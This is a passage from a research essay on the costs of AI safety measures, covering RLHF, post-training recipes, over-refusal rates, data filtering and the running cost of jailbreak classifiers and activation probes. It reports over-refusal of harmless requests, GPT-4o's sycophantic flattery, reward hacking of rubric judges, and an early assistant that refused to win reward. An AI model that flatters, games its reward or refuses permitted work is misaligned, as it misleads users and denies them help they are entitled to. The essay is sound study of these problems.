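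The next year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested RLHF itself in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found what they called severe alignment taxes in small models. But models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than their raw versions on almost every test when given only the question, and equally well when the prompt also contained worked examples. RLHF also improved large models' programming, although the feedback contained hardly any code.

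The results with worked examples suggest that RLHF improved scores by teaching the model what kind of answer is wanted. A raw model can learn this from examples in its prompt, and RLHF then adds nothing to its score. InstructGPT showed a weaker form of this pattern. Its answers were preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The training still has commercial value because most customers do not want to write examples for every request.

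Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training. But they compared their trained models with the raw model, and they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness at once. Contractors picked the more helpful of two answers in some conversations, and in others tried to provoke harmful behavior and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually the most harmful one.

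An experiment with those reward models gives a better indication of the tax from harmlessness training. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. The safety component therefore had a tax, which shrank as model size increased. An early version of the assistant showed the same tension. It learned that "I can't answer that" was enough to score well on dangerous requests, which made it hard to provoke but not very helpful, so the team had to train it on a larger share of ordinary requests.

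### How the method spread

OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, on its API in January 2021. InstructGPT became the API's default on 27 January 2022, which OpenAI called the first use of its alignment research in a product. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, published the following winter, lists ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant as products of the same sequence of steps. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in July 2023. Four leading developers had therefore used the method within 18 months of InstructGPT becoming OpenAI's default.

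*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces what happened next. Lambert and Timbers both worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows some of the recipes they list.

| Date | Model | Main steps after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Demonstrations, reward model, reinforcement learning |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Demonstrations, then several rounds of RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
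| July 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Six rounds in which a reward model selects good answers for more fine-tuning |
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | Mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |
| January 2026 | MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | About six specialist models, whose skills one general model then learns |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | The same idea with more than ten specialists, in two rounds |

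The big change came with R1 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces people's opinions with an automatic check. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and earns a reward of 1 if it answers 77. For code, a program runs what the model wrote and tests the output. The learning algorithms can stay the same as in RLHF, because only the source of the reward differs. By August 2026, *PaperGym* (2026) described RLVR as the dominant approach for training models to reason.

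Many requests, such as a request to explain an economic concept, have no checkable answer. Developers have started to use rubrics for these. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, a language model judges the answer on each one, and the results add up to a single reward.

The specialist models in the last two rows solve a problem like InstructGPT's losses on translation. Lambert and Timbers report that when developers train one model on mathematics, code and longer tasks together, the skills eventually start to compete. Developers now often train a separate model for each field. They then have a general model write its own answers and train it to choose each word more as the relevant specialist would. Losing one skill while learning another is thus an ordinary difficulty of post-training, and safety training is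 only one possible cause.

Little of the original recipe remains in models whose training is public. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that developers now use few human demonstrations, that AI-generated data probably matters much more than human rankings, and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Closed developers reveal less, but OpenAI's account of its practice in 2025 still included people's approval as a reward, alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with the company's written rules for its models.

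Post-training has become more expensive. It began as one pass through three steps, grew to six rounds, and later involved training a dozen models to produce one. Developers kept paying because the results were better. This fits poorly with the view that a method spreads because its development tax is low, and better with the decision rule, in which a large gain to the product can justify a large cost.

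### Safety measure or product improvement?

RLHF's developers and the companies that adopted it may have had different motives. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards aligning more powerful systems. Most machine-learning researchers Christiano had spoken to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and a prototype with the language models of 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. The method therefore had no commercial value for several years, and researchers who cared about alignment kept working on it.

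Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to suit their products, and distinguished this from their aim of aligning general-purpose models. But during training they prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. They asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final tests, and left training a model to refuse such requests to future work.

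The resulting model also followed instructions it should not have followed. When the researchers asked for text that was as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic answers than GPT-3 models of the same size. OpenAI acknowledged that training its models to follow instructions might make them easier to misuse, and said it would keep reviewing customers' applications, filtering unsafe answers and monitoring for abuse. In this respect, a measure with a negative tax increased the need for other safety measures that cost money and bring in no sales.

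Training against harm also spread. Anthropic collected separate data for it, and Meta built a separate reward model. Neither step was free, but both had some private benefit, because an assistant that insults people or helps plan a robbery embarrasses the company selling it.

Developers' actions after 2024 are better evidence of their motives than their statements. Once checkable rewards produced better models, developers made them the center of post-training, although a correct sum or a working program does not show whether a model is honest or safe. If companies had valued RLHF mainly as a safety measure, they would probably have been slower to reduce its role. However, they may have kept enough RLHF for safety and added checkable rewards for capability, and the public recipes cannot rule this out.

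### Training on approval and flattery

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong things. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement. InstructGPT already had a mild version of the underlying problem, in that it hedged on simple questions. For example, it said there were too many factors to predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

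In a much more serious case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

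OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release, when some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But its scores were good, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

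The episode casts doubt on inferring a negative alignment tax from users' preferences. The main evidence for InstructGPT's superiority was that people preferred its answers, but they also preferred those of the flattering GPT-4o, at least at first. A company that follows such preferences will adopt measures that make a model more pleasant, whether or not they make it more aligned. However, OpenAI withdrew a model that test users had liked, although no law required it to. This was easy because the previous version was ready to use. The company's promise to block future launches over such behavior, even when user tests look good, could burden it more by delaying releases.

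Training on user approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that more capable ones were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The trend was almost as strong among pretrained models without RLHF as among chat models. The incident at OpenAI shows that rewarding approval can make flattery much worse, but removing the thumbs-up signal would not necessarily eliminate it.

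The newer rewards don't avoid the problem altogether either. *PaperGym* lists reward hacking as one weakness of rubrics, since a model can learn to exploit whatever the judging model overlooks. A model has less to exploit when the judge is a program that checks a sum.

### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each model and calculated how closely models' rankings on that score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on safety. The table gives some results for chat models.

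| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, with an AI judge that imitates human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
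| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By this standard, MT-Bench measures capability as much as a mathematics test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that a developer can raise its "alignment" scores simply by training a larger model, and that progress on alignment with human preferences is hard to distinguish from general progress.

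However, correlations across models of very different sizes can hide a method's effect at a given size. People preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model more than 100 times larger, so something other than scale improved its score. Ren and colleagues could respond that some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, and that a score that rises with either scale or tuning is still a poor measure of safety.

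Their results explain why RLHF was easy for companies to adopt. Users reward most of what it improves, and those improvements also look like capability gains. The properties that did not improve with capability are hard for users to see, such as sycophancy and calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration errors were on average 11.5% larger in chat models than in base models. RLHF's success is therefore weak evidence about how readily developers would adopt a measure whose benefits users cannot see.

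### Christiano's defense of RLHF research

If RLHF made AI products more attractive, then alignment researchers may have helped speed up the race they were worried about. Christiano answered this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), shortly after ChatGPT's success. He mainly argued that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can study where they fail, and that several alignment proposals more ambitious than RLHF rely on the same components.

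Christiano also argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because fine-tuning on good examples worked nearly as well. He thought that companies would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and that ChatGPT became popular mostly because it was a free, convenient chat service built on a model whose abilities the public had underestimated.

One commenter disagreed strongly, and guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. The commenter later pointed to Bing's chatbot, Sydney, which had reportedly been trained without RLHF and behaved too erratically to be a viable product, though the report was a guess about Microsoft's methods. OpenAI's data offer a cleaner comparison. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. This is a considerable advantage, but it measures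 contractors' approval, which the extra training was meant to increase, rather than sales.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have built RLHF anyway, alignment researchers achieved nothing by building it first, and if not, they made AI more profitable and brought dangerous systems closer. The reply was that doing something sooner or differently can matter even if it would have happened eventually, and that any acceleration has to be weighed against the benefits. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his several years of work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

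Christiano did not defend everything called RLHF research. He thought further work needs an argument that it addresses an important problem, such as how to train models on tasks where people cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

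## Performance lost to safety training and refusals

RLHF made assistants so much more useful that most results obscure the performance lost to its safety component. The loss is easier to see in studies that take a working model and train it further for safety. These studies usually define the performance tax as S₀ − S₁, where S₀ is the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training and S₁ is its score afterward.

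The formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts from the raw pretrained model, but the paper's experiments start from models that already follow instructions, so the difference reflects only the added safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any rise in the score as a tax of zero, so its version of the formula never gives a negative tax.

The formula ignores the cost of training, and a fall of a point or two may be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well, and a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A bigger omission is the refusal of harmless requests, because general tests consist mostly of mathematics, programming and exam questions, which rarely look dangerous.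 A model could refuse half of all harmless questions about medicines and keep its full score.

### Forgetting during RLHF

An early study showed that the alignment tax grows as training continues. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to hold conversations. They then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

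The researchers tried stopping training early, penalizing large changes to the model, and training only a small set of added parameters. Each method preserved some of the model's old skills but gave up some of the reward, so the size of the tax depended on how much reward the researchers wanted.

The best remedy was also one of the simplest. It averages the model's parameters, also called weights, from before and after RLHF:

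new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. A developer can test several values without retraining. At nearly every reward level, averaging preserved more of the old skills than the other methods did. It also did better on two of three benchmarks than OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, which was to mix pretraining text into the new training.

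Lin and colleagues think this happens because the two models rely on partly different clues, which rarely fail together. Averaging should help most where both kinds of task need similar clues, as in the model's early layers, which represent words. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

Lin and colleagues then split the model into three parts and chose a separate α for each. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger open model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93. The gains were small, and they acknowledged that they had reduced the tax but not eliminated it.

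### Safety training of reasoning models

The largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model, on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions using either SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about each question, or DirectRefusal, in which it has one short, fixed thought and refuses. The reasoning score is the average of two mathematics tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

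| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it imposed a very large performance tax, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. The development tax was tiny, since the training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

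Models that lost more performance did not reliably become safer. After safety training with SafeChain, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little performance because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rephrase each safety example in its own words, kept the original wherever the new version was rambling or commented on the task instead of doing it, and then trained the model on the result.

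With the original DirectRefusal data, the model's average reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 18.5. With the rewritten data it fell only to 48.7, though the average safety score was slightly lower, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Much of the reasoning loss therefore came from training the model to imitate an unfamiliar style, which has nothing to do with safety. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, so a developer who trains on thousands may be harming the model's reasoning for little extra safety.

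### Removing the conflict between safety and skill

Another approach changes the training steps instead of the data. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of how much to change each weight. A change that makes the model safer can also make it worse at mathematics.

The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of each safety step that affects general skills. It first calculates gradients for a few hundred ordinary examples, to find the directions in which those skills are sensitive. If u is such a direction, with length one, and g is the safety gradient, the method uses

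g − (g · u)u

instead of g. In a model with only two weights, suppose that g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0). The method cancels the 3 and trains on (0, 4), so the first weight, which matters for general skills, stays as it was. The sensitive directions shift during training, so the program has to recalculate them every few steps.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on safety data.

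| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 |
| Handling deliberately altered text (AdvGLUE) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 |

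Projection recovered most of the loss on three of the four general tests, but almost none on altered text. It worked less well on Llama3.1-8B, where two rounds of ordinary safety training cut the instruction-following score from 67.28 to 43.25 and projection brought it back only to 57.67. Projection also lengthened fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so it partly reduces the performance tax but somewhat raises the development tax.

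Sun and colleagues use a gentler version, which alters the safety step only when that step would make reasoning worse, and they train on mathematics, code and safety at the same time. The average general scores of three small reasoning models changed by −0.68 to +1.45 points. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, MMLU fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while a score for the safety of the model's reasoning rose from 37.98 to 72.99. Their mathematical guarantee holds only for very small training steps, but the results suggest that safety training need not lower general test scores much, even for a very large model.

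### Refusals of harmless requests

After safety training, one of the small models that Sun and colleagues trained, with 7 billion parameters, scored just 0.68 points lower on general tests. But it refused 47.67% of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, up from 4.67% before the training.

This is over-refusal, a total loss of performance for the person who asked. The table compares several ways of training the same model. The safety score is the average result on two tests with harmful requests.

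| Version | False refusals | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| As DeepSeek released it | 4.67% | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00% | 59.32 |
| STAR-1, a set of reasoned refusals | 35.00% | 94.26 |
| RealSafe-R1, a similar method | 64.67% | 97.05 |
| SAVeR² | 47.67% | 98.99 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples added | 22.33% | 96.05 |

The last row shows the main remedy. Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that look suspicious, and rewarded the model for working out that they were harmless and giving a useful answer. This halved the rate of false refusals and lowered safety by about three points, but the rate was still nearly five times the starting rate.

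These rates come from research models and from prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal. If 1% of a product's harmless requests looked as suspicious as the test prompts, a 22.33% refusal rate on those requests would mean refusing about one harmless request in 450. That may be tolerable for a general assistant. A company selling to hospitals or security firms would receive a far larger share of suspicious-looking requests, so its alignment tax would be much higher.

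OpenAI reduced the problem in another way in 2025, when it began moving its models from outright refusals to partial safe answers. Refusal training classifies each request as acceptable or not, whereas the newer training evaluates the answer, so the model can give the harmless parts and leave out the rest. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together can learn what to keep apart and what to do after an accident, without getting instructions for producing a toxic gas. Sun and colleagues similarly included a reward that favors constructive advice over a bare refusal.

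Partial answers reduce the tax but make it harder to measure, because an answer that omits something useful does not count as a refusal.

### Thinner answers, and who gets them

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured this hidden loss by giving suspicious-looking but harmless prompts in six languages to four large open models and to copies of those models without their safety training. Another AI model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The loss was the share of comparisons that the copy won.

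The researchers used an unusual baseline, copies of the models altered to stop refusing, because nobody outside the companies can retrain these models without the safety data. One direction in a model's internal numbers largely controls whether it refuses, and removing that direction from the weights disables most refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

On the hardest prompts, refusals accounted for most of the performance loss. On the two easier sets, the safe models refused barely more often than the copies, yet the judge still often preferred the copies' answers. When both models answered, the judge's most common reason for preferring one answer was that it was more practical or more comprehensive. A developer that counted only refusals would have missed this loss.

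The performance loss also varied by language. With Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, speakers of Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai lost more performance than English speakers, and in many cases they also got less protection from harmful answers. The differences were smaller for Llama-3.3.

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. The copy won 57.4% of comparisons in English, but an average of 47.9% in four other languages. To check that this was not an effect of using altered copies, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point. Both received 60,000 ordinary examples in several languages. One then received 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The performance loss was again largest in English, where the version without safety examples won 57.9% of comparisons, against an average of 41.6% in the other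 languages.

This supports the baseline but weakens the broader claim that safety training reduces performance more for non-English speakers. The small model lost the most performance in the language of its safety data, and Yoon and colleagues think the larger Qwen3 loses little in other languages because its safety training barely works there. Which languages lose the most seems to depend on how each company trains its model, so a company that tests only in English may badly misjudge how much performance its other customers lose.

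It is even harder to tell whether such losses drive customers away. Less restricted image generators overtook DALL·E 2, but as Leike cautioned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, this was only a correlation. Stable Diffusion, for example, was also free to download, which would have attracted users even if it had the same restrictions as DALL·E 2. A fair test would offer customers the same product at the same price, with and without the restrictions.

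### Changing what the model reads

Developers can also change a model's pretraining data, before the model has any skills to lose. Tice and colleagues added documents they had invented about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data. When asked to choose between a good action and a tempting but harmful one, the resulting model picked the harmful one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions from sources that the documents did not cover, the rates were 6% and 40%.

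The effect persisted after both models went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 9% and 34%. Companies would also not have to start from scratch, because adding the documents in only the last 1% of training worked nearly as well.

The average score on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 points, but the losses were uneven. When the documents were present throughout training, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding them late left that score at 83% but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the team could not repeat runs to see how much of this was chance. The test of the models' choices also used only imagined situations, which is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do in a real one.

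Removing text from the training data is meant instead to keep the model from learning something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological weapons in two stages. A program searched every document for suspicious terms and approved more than 90% of the documents without further checks. A small language model then read the documents that contained two or more of the terms and decided which to remove.

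Filtering the text with the small model took 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. This share should fall as models grow, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the amount needed for training also rises with model size. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08%.

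The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated skills. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining. This matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so a developer whose model can search the web would need other safeguards too.

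Removing whole documents from training data can discard useful text, since a good textbook may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and parts of words instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their method preserved more knowledge of biology than removing whole documents did.

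Filtering also worked better as models grew. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It did little better than guessing on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect on predicting medical text, equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

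Filtering appears to cause almost no performance loss in these results, but only because the studies do not count the loss of the filtered subject itself. Removing virology from a model's training data would make the model no worse for programmers but much worse for vaccine developers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which the developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users.

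### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates in these studies range from a loss of 39 points to a small gain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. "Inevitably" is too strong, because two of the three small models that Sun and colleagues trained did slightly better afterward. Most of the variation seems to come from how researchers did the training.

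The performance lost to safety training depends heavily on the starting model. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5 points on MMLU after ordinary safety training, whereas s1.1-7B, a reasoning model of about the same size, lost 39 points on its reasoning tests. The tests and safety data differed, but the reasoning model was also more vulnerable because much of its score came from a round of fine-tuning that another round could undo.

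Model size is a less reliable guide to how much performance is lost. Anthropic's early experiments found severe taxes in small models and little or none in large ones. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, however, Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points on instruction following, with no clear trend. The results for the 671-billion-parameter model do not show whether larger models lose less either, because Sun and colleagues used a method designed to avoid the loss.

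The safety data probably matters most. Training only on 1,000 refusals, as Huang and colleagues did, teaches a model that refusing is always right. Companies generally mix safety examples with other material. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a final stage of training meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. The 31-point loss in the larger s1.1 model, though a good estimate of the damage from one crude procedure, is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance a company loses when it trains carefully. The companies are best placed to supply a better figure.

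### Which methods companies use

Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that industry mainly used fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, and that several alternatives from academic research had not spread widely. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use basic filtering of pretraining data for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Basic filtering is much coarser than removing single words, but Rathi works at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer has an interest in word-level removal.

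OpenAI's method of giving partial, safe answers is also in commercial use. The evidence for weight averaging, rewritten safety data, gradient projection and alignment pretraining still comes from experiments with open models, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so they may be using some of these methods.

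## The running cost of classifiers and monitoring

A company pays for safety training once per model, but it pays for a safeguard that runs beside the model every time someone uses the model. A typical example is a classifier, a second, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers for dangerous content. The classifier has to process much of the same text as the main model, so its cost grows with the number of users.

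The inference overhead depends on how much computing power the classifier uses compared with the model it guards. If the classifier uses 1 unit on a request and the main model uses 4, the overhead is 25%. If the main model is larger and uses 20 units, the same classifier adds 5%. A developer can reduce the overhead by choosing a smaller classifier, but smaller ones usually miss more harmful content.

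### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone scale up production of restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write example requests and answers based on these rules, then trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request, and the other scores the answer again after each token (a word or part of a word), so users can read the answer as the model writes it and the system can cut it off partway through.

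The prototype resisted jailbreaks well but was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version used classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

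Both costs are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues calculated the computing cost from a sample of real queries and an estimated cost per token, and assumed that the classifiers ran efficiently. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. It also averages over all topics, and the increase was larger for chemistry questions. When the researchers extended the method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

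Researchers at Anthropic have disagreed about whether this overhead and refusal rate were acceptable. Sharma and colleagues considered the improved version practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Several people worked on both papers, so they may have judged the old figures more harshly once they had a system with lower ones.

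### How the cost fell

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs.

| Design | Model guarded | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, better one if needed | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
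| Probe first, classifier if needed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The second design judges each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities. But it cost 50% more to run, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers as well as the requests, where a smaller model used to check the answers.

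The third design checks every exchange with a small classifier and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a better classifier that costs roughly three times as much. The first classifier can be overcautious, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a formula for the cost of such a system:

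cost = C₁ + f × C₂

Here C₁ is the cost of the first check, C₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of harmless traffic that gets a second check. If the second check costs 1 unit, the third design costs ⅓ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first check accounts for 77% of that, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

The third design cost 5.4 times less than the second, but only part of this saving came from using two stages. More efficient software and a newer model for the second check together reduced the cost by a factor of three.

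To cut the cost much further, Anthropic used a probe as a cheaper first check. The probe reuses computations from the main model. As the model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

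Monitoring a model with a probe, a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activations, takes very little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that uses the activations from all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

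In the final design, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the formula gives a cost of 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the third design's 0.43, the same reduction Cunningham and colleagues report, and about a fortieth of the second design's cost.

Lowering the running cost did not noticeably weaken the system. For exchanges that get a second check, it combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours, the lowest rate for any of the designs, but one case is too few to show that the final design is safer than the others. According to the earlier study, screening can also introduce a weakness, because anything the first check misses never reaches the second.

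If the first design adds 23.7% overhead, these ratios imply that the second adds 23.7% × 1.5 = 35.6% and the final design adds a fortieth of that, about 0.9%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The calculation is approximate because the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the final design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 belongs to Anthropic's larger line of models, so the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 was probably somewhat higher than 1%.

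Most of the fall in refusals came before Anthropic introduced two-stage checks or probes. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But by the time of the four-way comparison, the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

### Deployment before the cost fell

Anthropic began running classifiers of the first kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at first only to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their computing overhead as "moderate" and gives no percentage. The final design, which uses less computing, came later, with a month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025.

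No law required the classifiers in May 2025. Anthropic's own policy required stronger protection for models above a certain capability level, and the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached it. Anthropic activated the classifiers as a precaution and to get practice before a model clearly needed them. It offered exemptions to vetted organizations. These exemptions reduce false refusals for legitimate researchers, but staff must verify who the researchers are.

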